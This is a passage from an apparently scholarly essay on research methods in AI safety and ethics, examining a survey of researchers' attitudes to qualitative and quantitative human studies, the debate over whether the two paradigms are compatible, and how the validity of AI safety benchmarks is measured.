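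There is no obvious cutoff for a negligible difference. The average difference would be 0.5 points if half the respondents rated quantitative research one point higher and the rest rated the two equally. Some readers might call this trivial, while others might see a bias that could get a grant proposal rejected. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theory to guide them use the smallest effect that they have enough participants to detect. This is practical, but it makes the definition of negligible depend on the budget. Someone who wants to know whether qualitative proposals are judged fairly would do better to choose a margin based on its consequences.

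The survey can show much less about a single research area. It had 32 technical researchers, and with the same standard deviation, the standard error of their average would be 0.23. Even if that average were zero, the 90% interval would run from −0.39 to 0.39, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 0.3 points. A real lean among them would need to be about two thirds of a point to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, compared with about 0.4 points for the full sample. Under Lakens's formula, a study would need about 160 respondents for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.3 points, assuming there is truly no lean. It would need that many in each area to establish equivalence separately for each.

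The correction for multiple tests guards against false positives but also makes a real lean slightly harder to detect, so anyone who treats a non-significant result as good news is more likely to get one.

However, the same test did detect the same respondents' preference for field studies. This makes an equally strong preference for quantitative research less likely, though the smallest preference the test can detect also depends on how much the answers vary.

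An equivalence test would not rule out a split either, because it tests only the average. If the evenly divided sample had 920 people instead of 92, its 90% interval would run from −0.22 to 0.22. The two kinds of research would then count as equivalent within a margin of 0.3, even though nobody in the sample would accept both.

### What the questions measured

The survey's question about willingness concerned usefulness in the respondent's own work, so a respondent could rate a method highly without thinking it can justify a belief. For example, an engineer might rate qualitative research highly because user interviews are a good source of ideas for experiments, but believe nothing the users said until an experiment confirmed it.

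The survey items also name types of data rather than research paradigms. A positivist and an interpretivist could both give "interview data" the top rating and still reject each other's papers. Their equal ratings would show that both are willing to collect interviews, but not whether they agree on what makes an interview study good or whether anyone can consistently accept both positivist and interpretivist assumptions.

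The quantitative item is also limited to research with people, since Bo and colleagues told respondents that studies of existing datasets did not count. Respondents were therefore comparing two ways of studying people. AI safety researchers often choose instead between interviewing people and running a benchmark that involves no participants. A researcher who rates surveys and interviews equally might still trust a benchmark far more than either.

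The survey does contain some data on this. In the scenario about human extinction, respondents rated both interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems and computational tests for signs that an AI system's values conflict with human ones. Bo and colleagues report only the overall comparison between methods that do and don't involve people, but they could compare these two ratings directly. The comparison would be rough, since it would cover only one risk and use a single question about each method, and it would again be about usefulness.

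*Attitudes and practices of open data, preprinting, and peer-review*, which reports a survey of Croatian scientists, warns that researchers generally do not consider a single question the best way to measure an attitude, and that studies can get different results merely because they word their questions differently. In an extreme case described by Coda Story, Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, surveyed colleagues with a question about the colour of grass, expecting them to agree. Instead they argued about whether colour is a property of objects or only of perception, and the data were nearly worthless. "Qualitative research" probably causes less confusion than "green", but respondents who had never done any could easily have had different things in mind.

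### Who answered

Bo and colleagues do not state how many people they invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated. Respondents were not paid, so people with no interest in research with human participants had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

Bo and colleagues argue that they probably reached too few researchers who resist such work, so the true effects are stronger than the ones they measured. This is plausible for the gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers. If the missing sceptics are mostly technical, including them would lower the technical ratings and widen the gap.

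The same argument, however, undermines the conclusion about quantitative and qualitative research. If the missing sceptics dislike all research with people, they would rate both kinds low. Including them would leave the average balance near zero but make it less likely that the field accepts either kind. If they dislike only qualitative research, including them would move the average towards quantitative research. For example, if the 93 respondents averaged zero and 31 missing researchers averaged +2, all 124 would average +0.5. A biased sample can therefore understate a divide between areas and overstate agreement about methods.

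The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI and not through the AI ethics conferences, where qualitative papers are common, so they may have missed many people who prefer interviews.

The overall average also depends on how many respondents come from each area. Suppose technical researchers average +0.6, sociotechnical researchers −0.6, and everyone else zero. With the survey's 32 technical and 26 sociotechnical respondents out of 93, the overall average is 0.04, which looks like balance. If the field were 70% technical and 10% sociotechnical, the average would be 0.36. Nobody knows the field's true proportions, and they depend on who counts as an AI safety or ethics researcher.

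A larger survey would help with some of this. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe how 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to rate their agreement with one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of those invited, 6,807 (34%) responded. Vickers and colleagues warn that surveys of small groups of specialists are prone to self-selection. But a large sample can also be unrepresentative if enthusiasts are more likely to answer, and two thirds of these scientists did not respond. It may be more useful to copy how little the survey asked of people. Nearly all the invitations came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and the survey took about ten seconds, so even scientists with little interest in the subject might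 have answered.

### When agreement among experts is evidence for a method

Even if a better survey established that most researchers consider both kinds of research acceptable, those researchers could still be wrong. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement is good evidence only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions for this: the experts share standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence support their view, and the experts are socially diverse.

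Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Several types of study seem to support it, but tobacco companies paid for all of them, so it could easily be false. Researchers also have a stake in the methods they have spent years on. Interviewers have a reason to believe that interviews are sound, and people who build benchmarks have a reason to believe that benchmarks are enough. Approval of qualitative research would therefore be especially valuable from people whose careers have never depended on it, provided they know enough to judge it.

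Many of the researchers surveyed may not know enough about a method to judge it. Technical and governance researchers reported about twice as much difficulty as sociotechnical researchers from not knowing how to do human studies. Someone who knows little about a method may approve of it only out of politeness, or disapprove only because it is unfamiliar.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why competence matters. In its simplest form, if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If each of 93 people has a 60% chance of judging a method correctly, the majority will be right about 97% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because of a shared misconception, that falls to about 3%. Miller reports that it is unclear when real groups meet the theorem's conditions. Researchers who attended the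 same courses and submit papers to the same conferences are hardly independent judges of the methods those courses taught.

He also relays the philosopher Steve Fuller's distinction between essential and accidental consensus. In an essential consensus, a group decides together using shared standards. In an accidental one, people hold the same view for separate reasons, and the standard example is a random group of people answering a survey. A technical researcher might rate interviews highly because they help in designing better benchmarks, while a sociotechnical researcher rates them highly because they reveal what harm feels like. The two give the same answer but might disagree about whether a particular interview study had proved anything.

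Miller thinks of consensus as a joint commitment to let a view stand as the group's position, rather than as the sum of its members' private beliefs. On that account, a field accepts qualitative research when its reviewers, supervisors and funders treat it as a legitimate basis for conclusions. One sociotechnical interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study said that AI safety does not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. This could be true even if most researchers are privately open to such studies.

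People answering a survey privately have less reason to present a united front than experts making a public statement. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. But private opinions can still be wrong, so counting them cannot replace checking whether the conclusions researchers draw with a method turn out to be right.

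### Testing acceptance directly

The survey is evidence against the common suspicion that AI safety and ethics researchers overwhelmingly dismiss qualitative research with people. If four fifths of respondents had rated quantitative research higher, the test would almost certainly have found a significant difference. It is therefore reasonable to believe that researchers like these don't overwhelmingly prefer either kind of research for their own work. The survey doesn't show whether they think both kinds can justify beliefs, and Bo and colleagues write that many interviewees described a bias towards technical methods and metrics.

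A direct test would ask respondents to read short descriptions of carefully conducted studies, each paired with a claim, and rate whether the study could justify believing the claim. One description might pair interviews of 20 chatbot users with the claim that some people's reliance fades over time, and another might pair the same interviews with the claim that chatbots cause dependence. A single rating for "qualitative research" would not separate these two judgments.

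Researchers could also keep the claim the same and randomly vary whether respondents see interviews, a trial or a benchmark as the evidence for it. Differences in the ratings would then be due to the method rather than the topic. This would provide the missing comparison between benchmarks and interviews, which matters more to AI safety than comparing interviews with questionnaires.

The researchers should ask separate questions about usefulness in the respondent's own work, the quality of typical studies, and whether the evidence would be enough for a policy decision. Researchers in other fields have taken similar approaches. Zaatut (2025), in *Criminologists’ perceptions of qualitative and quantitative methods in criminology and criminal justice*, studied how 340 criminologists view the legitimacy, value and contribution of both kinds of method. Roberts and Povee (2014), in *A brief measure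 of attitudes toward mixed methods research in psychology*, gave 42 statements to 274 psychology students, academics and psychologists, and used the answers to select 12 that measure four aspects of people's attitudes. The researchers would have to balance better measurement against response rate, because a longer questionnaire would probably put off more people than a ten-second survey does.

Respondents also need a way to say that they do not know a method well enough to judge it. Without one, a technical researcher who has never read an interview study has to choose a number, and a rating in the middle of the scale can mean either that the respondent does not know the method or that they have considered it and have doubts. The researchers should also ask about respondents' experience with each kind of research, to check whether people who know both agree with people who know only one.

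The analysis should first set which rating counts as acceptance, then report how many respondents accept both kinds of research, only one, or neither. These shares would show a split that an average hides. If 74 of 93 respondents accepted both, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 70% to 87%. If 26 of 32 technical researchers did, it would be about 65% to 91%. At 65%, about a third of technical researchers would reject at least one kind, and an author who submitted an interview study to three randomly chosen technical reviewers would probably get at least one such reviewer.

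## Whether the two paradigms can be held together

Even if most researchers accept both quantitative and qualitative research, they may be contradicting themselves. In the 1980s some scholars of education argued that the two kinds of research rest on opposed theories of knowledge, so that nobody can consistently accept both. Howe (1988), in *Against the Quantitative-Qualitative Incompatibility Thesis or Dogmas Die Hard*, calls this view the incompatibility thesis. With its unstated third step added, the argument runs as follows:

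1. Quantitative methods presuppose positivism, and qualitative methods presuppose interpretivism.
2. Positivism and interpretivism contradict each other.
3. Nobody can consistently rely on two methods whose presuppositions contradict each other.
4. Therefore, nobody can consistently combine quantitative and qualitative methods, or accept both as sources of knowledge.

The conclusion follows only if "presuppose" means that a method produces knowledge only if the paradigm behind it is true. A looser link, such as interpretivists' habit of using interviews, would not be enough.

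*Mixed Methods Research* (Johnson and Onwuegbuzie, 2004) presents Guba as a leading defender of the incompatibility thesis. But in their 1994 chapter, Guba and Lincoln argue only for the second premise. They write that for constructivists, either there is a "real" reality or there is not, and that nobody can reconcile the two answers any more than a flat earth with a round one. They add in passing that one might want to treat the physical and human realms differently. This exception could matter a great deal, because a person could believe that the number of messages somebody sends to a chatbot is a fact independent of any observer, and also that the user and the interviewer work out the meaning of the relationship together.

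Guba and Lincoln reject the first premise. They hold that researchers may use either kind of method with any paradigm, and they want students of constructivism to master both. Howe reports that other incompatibilists, such as Smith and Heshusius, also let researchers mix techniques. These writers think the paradigms conflict over what makes a finding count as knowledge. On this narrower version of the thesis, a researcher may use questionnaires and interviews in one study but must justify the conclusions by a single theory of knowledge.

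### Howe's reply

Howe begins with research practice, where "qualitative data" can refer to how researchers measure something or to what kind of thing it is. Critical thinking is qualitative in the second sense because it involves beliefs and intentions, yet schools routinely score it. If a school replaces pass and fail with grades from A to F, its students' work does not become a different kind of thing. The dependence score in Fang and colleagues' chatbot experiment is likewise a numerical measure of something qualitative, the participants' feelings.

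Quantitative researchers also rely heavily on judgment. Howe quotes Huberman's rhetorical estimate that perhaps 20% of what goes into a study has scientific grounds, and that the earlier studies behind that 20% are themselves "20% topsoil and 80% landfill". In the chatbot experiment, for example, people had to decide that distress at separation counts as dependence, even though a computer could calculate the regression.

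An incompatibilist could concede all this, because two researchers may both use judgment and still disagree about what makes a judgment correct. Howe's more important argument is that incompatibilists assume a paradigm determines which methods are legitimate, while nothing researchers learn by using those methods can count against the paradigm. He thinks researchers should be willing to change the paradigm, and he compares those who aren't to a drunkard who drops his key in the dark but searches under a street lamp because the light is better there.

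His example is behaviourism. In the early twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists adopted the positivists' account of natural science, which ruled out mental concepts and people's reports about themselves. They promised elaborate scientific theories and, in Howe's view, failed to deliver them. The disappointing results gave psychologists good reason to revise the account of science that had guided the research.

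Smith and Heshusius had already objected that "what works" cannot serve as a foundation, because what counts as working depends on the paradigm. The objection is partly right. A positivist might call a study of chatbot companions successful if it predicts who will find it hard to stop using them, while an interpretivist might want to understand what stopping means to the user. But the two can share some tests. If both expect a group of users to give up their companions within a year, and nobody does, both need to explain why they were wrong. Howe's approach works best where people with different paradigms share at least some aims.

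Howe also denies that a method's origin commits its users to a philosophy. Astronomy grew out of astrology, but astronomers do not rely on astrology. He accepts that paradigms and methods are closely related in practice, and jokes that a positivist ethnographer would be "a weird duck indeed". But the first premise requires that such an ethnographer be impossible, not just unusual.

### Pragmatism and the question of truth

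Howe's position comes from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that judges ideas largely by the consequences of believing and using them. Johnson and Onwuegbuzie use the work of its founders, Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, to defend mixed methods research, which combines quantitative and qualitative methods in one study. They advise researchers to choose whatever combination of methods best answers their question. They see little practical point in distinguishing between two views of reality if the difference doesn't affect how anyone does research.

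Researchers' philosophical views sometimes affect what they do, for example when two coders read an interview differently. Johnson and Onwuegbuzie accept this, but suspect that many philosophical differences do not affect practice.

They also think most researchers have moved away from the extremes. Many on both sides now agree that background knowledge affects what people observe, that more than one theory can fit the same data, and that values influence what researchers study and how they interpret it. A statistician who believes all this is not a strict positivist, so the second premise applies to fewer people than it seems to.

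Johnson and Onwuegbuzie offer pragmatism as a middle position, but they side with the realists against strong constructivism. They point out that driving on the right in Britain will eventually cause a collision, whatever reality the driver has constructed. They suggest that when qualitative researchers write of "multiple realities", they should usually write of multiple perspectives or beliefs. This would remove the contradiction, because a user who believes that a chatbot loves them and an engineer who believes that it doesn't can have different perspectives on one situation. But constructivists like Guba and Lincoln mean something stronger by the phrase and would reject this rewording.

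The usual objection to pragmatism is that its followers avoid the question of truth. Newton's physics worked for Newton and Einstein's for Einstein, so if truth were simply whatever works, the universe would have had to change its nature in between, which it did not. Howe replies that careful pragmatists do not define truth this way, and that if they did, they would have to say the earth was flat for as long as that belief worked. They offer no theory of truth, and they choose between theories using criteria such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and consistency.

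The objection applies more strongly to Johnson and Onwuegbuzie. In their summary of classical pragmatism, theories "become true" to different degrees according to how well they currently work. They admit that pragmatism has trouble with beliefs that are useful but untrue and that "useful" can be vague, and they relay the complaint that pragmatists sometimes fail to say for whom a solution is useful. All three problems could arise with chatbots. A company might find it useful to believe that its companion app makes nobody dependent, because the belief lets it release the product, but the belief could be false and users could suffer.

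Howe's version can handle this case because the company's belief fails the test of accuracy. However, accuracy here seems to mean agreement with what is really happening to the users, which is close to the ordinary idea of truth that the critics wanted to keep. Howe has shown that researchers can do without a theory of truth, which is enough for many disputes about method. For example, researchers can find out whether users stopped opening an app without first settling what truth is. Howe's argument is less helpful when they disagree about what would make an account of a friendship accurate.

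### One logic or two cultures

Political scientists had a related dispute that did not depend on theories of truth. In *Designing Social Inquiry*, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) argue that the differences between quantitative and qualitative research are "only stylistic". In their view, all good social research uses the same logic of inference. Researchers draw conclusions that go beyond what they have observed, make their procedures public so that others can check them, and report how uncertain the conclusions are.

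The same logic applies to research on a single event because a theory usually has many observable implications. Someone with a theory of revolutions can test it against interviews with revolutionaries, events in remote communities and the statements of party leaders, even if there has been only one revolution. King and colleagues think qualitative researchers would benefit from following the rules more explicitly. They say that failing to give reasonable estimates of uncertainty is perhaps the most serious problem with qualitative research in political science.

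Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, reply that the two traditions have different aims. Quantitative researchers usually start with a cause and estimate its average effect across many cases. Qualitative researchers often start with an outcome and look for what caused it in particular cases, as investigators did after the space shuttle Challenger exploded. To answer "What causes democracy?", a quantitative researcher would estimate the average effect of something like economic development, while a qualitative researcher would ask what produced democracy in one or more particular countries.

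The same thing would happen with the question "What makes people dependent on chatbots?" A quantitative researcher might ask how much a relationship-seeking chatbot raises dependence on average. A qualitative researcher might ask why a certain user became dependent, and look for a combination of causes. An answer to the second question could look like this invented formula:

Dependence = (bereavement AND relationship-seeking chatbot) OR (isolation AND nightly use)

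According to this formula, a relationship-seeking chatbot is an essential part of one combination that is sufficient for dependence. It is not sufficient by itself, because it makes only bereaved people dependent, and it is not necessary, because isolated people who use any chatbot every night also become dependent. Mahoney and Goertz report that qualitative researchers often think of causes in this way.

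Suppose that researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a relationship-seeking chatbot and 1,000 to a neutral one. In each group, 100 people are bereaved and nobody is isolated. If the formula is right, all 100 bereaved people with the relationship-seeking chatbot become dependent, and nobody else does. The average effect is:

100/1,000 − 0/1,000 = 10 percentage points

That figure is correct, but the researchers would get the same one if the chatbot raised everybody's risk by 10 points. They could tell the two situations apart by comparing bereaved people with the rest, provided they had thought to ask about bereavement. An interviewer who wanted to know why one user became dependent might well have learned of the bereavement. If one bereaved person used the relationship-seeking chatbot without becoming dependent, the average would fall only from 10 to 9.9 points, but the claim that the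 combination is sufficient for dependence would be false.

King and colleagues are right that both questions are about what would have happened otherwise. The average effect compares people who received the chatbot with similar people who did not, and the explanation of one case implies that this user would not have become dependent without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so both conclusions go beyond the data and are uncertain. This does not make the remaining differences merely stylistic, since a design that works well for one question can leave the other unanswered. Mahoney and Goertz themselves regard the two approaches as complementary.

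Neither side in this dispute tries to reconcile positivism with interpretivism. King and colleagues say they "sidestep" questions about the nature of truth and relativism, and assume that people can have some uncertain knowledge of an external world. Mahoney and Goertz leave out research whose main goal is not causal explanation, including some interpretive work. The dispute still counts against the first premise of the incompatibility argument, because it shows that many qualitative researchers are not interpretivists and study cases closely to find real causes.

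### Whether the methods are incommensurable

The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the debate much of its vocabulary, including "paradigm", in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that the theories before and after a scientific revolution are incommensurable, or lacking a common measure. *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* describes two reasons why this idea worried philosophers. The first is that terms seemed to change their meaning so much that people could not easily compare theories or communicate across them. One of Kuhn's examples is mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics but can be converted into energy in Einstein's. The second is that the standards for judging theories also seemed to vary with the theory or paradigm.

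Bo and colleagues use related language when they report a "gap in commensurability" between technical methods and research with people. They attribute researchers' different views of which human studies give valid evidence largely to epistemic incompatibility and unfamiliarity with the methods. Only epistemic incompatibility resembles what Kuhn had in mind, because a technical researcher who has never designed an interview study can learn how.

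Kuhn's idea also applies better to theories that replace each other than to disciplines that work side by side. Physicists had to choose between Newton and Einstein because both theories covered the same motions. In AI safety, one researcher may test whether a model gives dangerous advice while another interviews people about why they trust it. They are studying different things, so neither approach has to replace the other.

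Changes of meaning do cause trouble between quantitative and qualitative researchers. Mahoney and Goertz discuss a theory that a certain kind of state is necessary and sufficient for sustained high economic growth. A statistician might translate this as a positive association between such states and economic development, which is a different and weaker claim. But Mahoney and Goertz explain the difference in a paragraph that readers from either tradition can follow, so people can correct the mistake, and it doesn't show that the two groups can't understand each other.

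Differences in standards are harder to remove. In *Toward an alternative dialogue between the social and natural sciences*, Persson, Hornborg and colleagues (2018) warn that sustainability researchers often underestimate how much the natural and social sciences conflict in their assumptions about what exists. In AI research, this kind of conflict would probably appear when a team had to agree on one conclusion. If scores on a well-being scale stay flat while users describe a loss of independence, the team has to decide whether the users have been harmed, and its members may disagree about what harm is.

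Howe counts Kuhn among the pragmatists and cites him for the view that scientists can choose rationally between theories by criteria such as accuracy and scope, even though no mechanical rule determines the choice. So Kuhn's work does not imply that any standard is as good as any other. People who share these criteria may weigh them differently, but they can still use them to argue for one theory over another.

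### Pluralism and the rejection of bad work

Miller, Baird and colleagues (2008), in *Epistemological Pluralism*, propose that research teams should recognise several valid ways of knowing and keep negotiating how to use them together. They were writing about systems in which people and nature affect each other, such as cities and fisheries. They object to teams in which one discipline sets the questions and the others only help answer them. For example, an ecologist might design a project and only later invite a social scientist, who then has to work within ecological theory. Bo and colleagues draw on this idea for AI safety and ethics, and also warn against "human-washing", which means including research with people only for show.

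Miller and colleagues use wildlife management in Alaska to illustrate the harm of relying on one way of knowing. Government agencies banned the spring hunting of waterfowl, and Alaska's indigenous people also faced a moratorium on hunting bowhead whales. Both measures caused considerable hardship and rested on scientific assumptions that later proved false. The officials responsible had not considered indigenous knowledge. The case is a good reason to consult more than one source of knowledge, but only because the assumptions were false for scientists and hunters alike. If each community had its own truth about the animals, the scientists would have made no mistake. The case therefore supports using several kinds of evidence about one world better than it supports the existence of several worlds.

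Critics of pluralism object that it provides no rule for rejecting bad work. The objection has some force against Miller and colleagues, who leave both the standards of validity and the usefulness of each perspective to continual negotiation. They do write that they are not promoting an "epistemic free-for-all" and that some perspectives may be inappropriate for some projects. But they also acknowledge that power can be unequal in these negotiations, so a perspective could lose because its supporters have less money or prestige. In a technical AI laboratory, the interviewers would probably have less power.

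Pluralists can borrow rules from other fields. King and colleagues would reject any study, quantitative or qualitative, whose author concealed how the conclusions followed from the data. Johnson and Onwuegbuzie list checks that qualitative researchers already use, such as asking participants to review the findings, looking for cases that do not fit, and letting an outsider audit the analysis. People who disagree about the nature of reality can still agree that a study fails by these standards if it claims most users feel abandoned after an update but its author ignored the interviewees who welcomed it.

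Constructivists have more difficulty producing standards of their own. Guba and Lincoln offer credibility in place of internal validity and transferability in place of external validity, but concede that the resemblance to positivist standards makes these criteria suspect. They add a second set, which includes fairness and whether a study helps people understand one another's views, but admit that the question of quality is "not well resolved". A study that meets both of these criteria can still be wrong about what caused a problem.

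### How human-computer interaction admitted interpretive research

Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and experience computers, also began as a technical field. *The Three Paradigms of HCI* (2007), by Harrison, Tatar and Sengers, describes the field's history in three waves. The first came from engineering and focused on the fit between people and machines. The second came from cognitive science and added theories of what happens simultaneously in the computer and in the user's mind. In the third, researchers working on subjects such as educational technology and computers that respond to emotion took up questions that the earlier approaches handled badly. Harrison and colleagues provisionally named this wave the "phenomenological matrix", after phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience.

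They argued that the new approaches belonged together and gave a central place to criteria that the field then treated as marginal. They also asked their colleagues how a field with such different traditions should decide what counts as legitimate research. Since then, qualitative research has become ordinary in at least parts of HCI. In the review of equity research described earlier, qualitative HCI papers outnumbered quantitative ones by more than two to one, though that review covers only one topic and qualitative papers are not necessarily interpretive.

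Publication has not ended the disagreement. Bo and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Soden, Toombs and Thomas, write that people in HCI still often sideline or misinterpret interpretive and qualitative methods because of the field's technical origins. Bo and colleagues add that the methods gained acceptance only through deliberate advocacy, and suggest that AI safety and ethics researchers could learn from this. HCI's history shows that a technical field can make room for interpretive work without first resolving the philosophical dispute. It also suggests that reviewers can accept a kind of paper before they know how to judge it.

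Advocates can win acceptance for a bad method as well as a good one. Psychologists once widely accepted behaviourism, and if Howe is correct, its rules for research were a mistake. Better evidence for a method would be a record of finding errors that other methods missed. Bo and colleagues give an example from explainable AI, where researchers built tools on the assumption that people work better with AI systems they can understand. Studies with people then found that explanations can make users rely on AI too much and make worse decisions. These findings are a good argument for research with human participants. To make the same argument for interpretive research in particular, its supporters would need cases where interpretation, and not just the presence of participants, revealed the error.

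Acceptance can also be reversed. Howe wrote in 1988 that it was "high time to close down" the debate, but his later article *Isolating Science from the Humanities* argues that official demands for "scientifically based" research in education had brought back the incompatibility thesis.

### The weakest premise

The first premise is the weakest. Guba and Lincoln reject it, although they argue more firmly than almost anyone that the paradigms contradict each other. Political scientists who use case studies to find causes are counterexamples, as are positivists who conduct interviews. Certain methods are historically associated with certain philosophies, but that association is too weak to support the conclusion. Someone can therefore accept both surveys and interviews without contradiction.

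The second premise is more secure, at least for the strong versions of each view. A person cannot believe both that an interview reports a fact that existed before the conversation and that the same fact came into being during it. Researchers can avoid the contradiction by holding a milder view or by applying the two views to different things, but calling themselves pragmatists does not resolve it.

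Researchers who use both kinds of evidence can say that one confirms the other only if they assume both are evidence of the same thing. For example, if they write that an interview confirmed a chatbot user's high dependence score on a questionnaire, they are assuming that the score and the interview are both evidence of how dependent the user really is. A strict constructivist could compare the two but could not call their agreement confirmation in that sense.

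If two coders interpret an interview with a user differently, a positivist reviewer will see an error, while an interpretivist may see two legitimate readings. The author has to decide which it is before drawing a conclusion about the user.

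## How AI behaviour and harm are turned into numbers

Before researchers can report that a chatbot insulted people in 3% of its replies, they have to decide what counts as an insult. They can disagree about this, just as qualitative researchers can disagree about how to code an interview. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe where such decisions enter a measurement, using a framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

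### From a concept to a score

The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including what an observer would see if the concept were present. The measurement instrument is the procedure for observing it, such as guidelines for human annotators or a program that classifies text. The measurement is the number the instrument produces.

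Wallach and colleagues apply the framework to a system's tendency to produce text that demeans social groups. The table follows their example and adds the judgements people make at each level.

| Level | In the example | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All social groups, and everything people might mean by "demeaning" | What the measurement is for |
| Systematized concept | Women, people over 40 and people with disabilities; patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease; a count of each pattern, added together | Which groups to include, which patterns are demeaning, and whether all patterns should count equally |
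| Measurement instrument | Annotators who count the patterns by following written guidelines | Whether to use linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers, and what to tell them about unclear cases |
| Measurement | A total for a set of outputs | Which outputs to sample, whether each one contains a pattern, and whether the total is good enough for its purpose |

Adding up the counts is the only arithmetic, and every other step depends on what words mean and what matters about them. For instance, an annotator may have to decide whether a joke comparing older people to fine wine equates them with an object.

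Wallach and colleagues recommend several checks on the result, some of them also qualitative. For example, people with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". Other checks compare numbers. Tests of convergent validity check that scores resemble those from another sound measure of demeaning text, and tests of discriminant validity check that they differ from scores for something else, such as text that is merely hostile. Researchers should also consider how people will use the scores. A company that uses them to suppress demeaning text might block a disabled user who wants help writing about their own life.

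Separating the definition from the instrument lets people who cannot judge the software argue about what it should detect. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers who were given no precise definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

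### How a definition can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each answer the same 50 prompts, producing 100 outputs. Some contain a dehumanising comparison, such as likening a group to vermin. Others contain patronising praise, such as calling a disabled person inspirational for going to work. No output contains both. A narrow definition of demeaning text covers only the comparisons, and a broad one also covers the praise.

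| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a dehumanising comparison | 12 | 3 |
| Outputs with patronising praise | 2 | 24 |
| Demeaning under the narrow definition | 12 of 50 (24%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Demeaning under the broad definition | 14 of 50 (28%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

Model A is four times as demeaning as Model B under the narrow definition, but Model B is almost twice as demeaning as Model A under the broad one. Both differences are statistically significant and nobody misread an output, so collecting more outputs would probably not resolve the conflict.

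The broad definition also treats the two kinds of text as equally bad. If a comparison counts *w* times as much as an instance of praise, the totals are:

Model A = 12*w* + 2

Model B = 3*w* + 24

The totals are equal when *w* is about 2.4. Someone who thinks likening people to vermin is three times as bad as calling them inspirational should therefore rank Model A as worse, even under the broad definition. Simple addition sets *w* at 1, a moral judgement that few readers of the total would notice.

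Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found something similar with real models. They gave 13 freely available models the prompts from five safety benchmarks and graded every response with all five benchmarks' scorers, each of which is a language model with written instructions for recognising unsafe answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the responses to that benchmark's own prompts as unsafe, because it treats almost any answer as a failure. The StrongREJECT scorer marked about 45% of the same responses as unsafe, and the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked 12%.

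The ranking of the models also changed. A few models stayed near the safe or unsafe end under every combination of prompts and scorer, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Changing the scorer usually altered the results more than changing the prompts, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this evidence suggestive because they tested so few models.

They also checked how closely the benchmarks agreed on particular harms, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. When they read the prompts that caused the most disagreement, they found many borderline cases. For example, some scorers count an explanation of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information as harmful, while others count only usable instructions.

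### How benchmark makers justify their measures

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well researchers connect benchmarks to the concepts they are supposed to measure. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed clearly irrelevant articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

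About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the articles therefore gave either a contested definition or none. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures its concept. The standard for evidence was fairly low, since an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count.

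Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose that two models score 80% and 84% on 200 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so the model with the higher score could be the worse one. A table with only the two scores would not show this uncertainty.

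Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show that a benchmark can be valid for one claim and not another. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data.

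The review's percentages are themselves based on judgements. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts therefore often disagreed about matters such as whether a definition was contested. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

These results show that readers often cannot tell which benchmarks are sound. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites them and concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That conclusion goes too far, because a benchmark can measure its concept well even if nobody has written down why, and a contested definition can still be clear enough for readers to know what a score means.

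Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Just 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

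### Measuring validity itself

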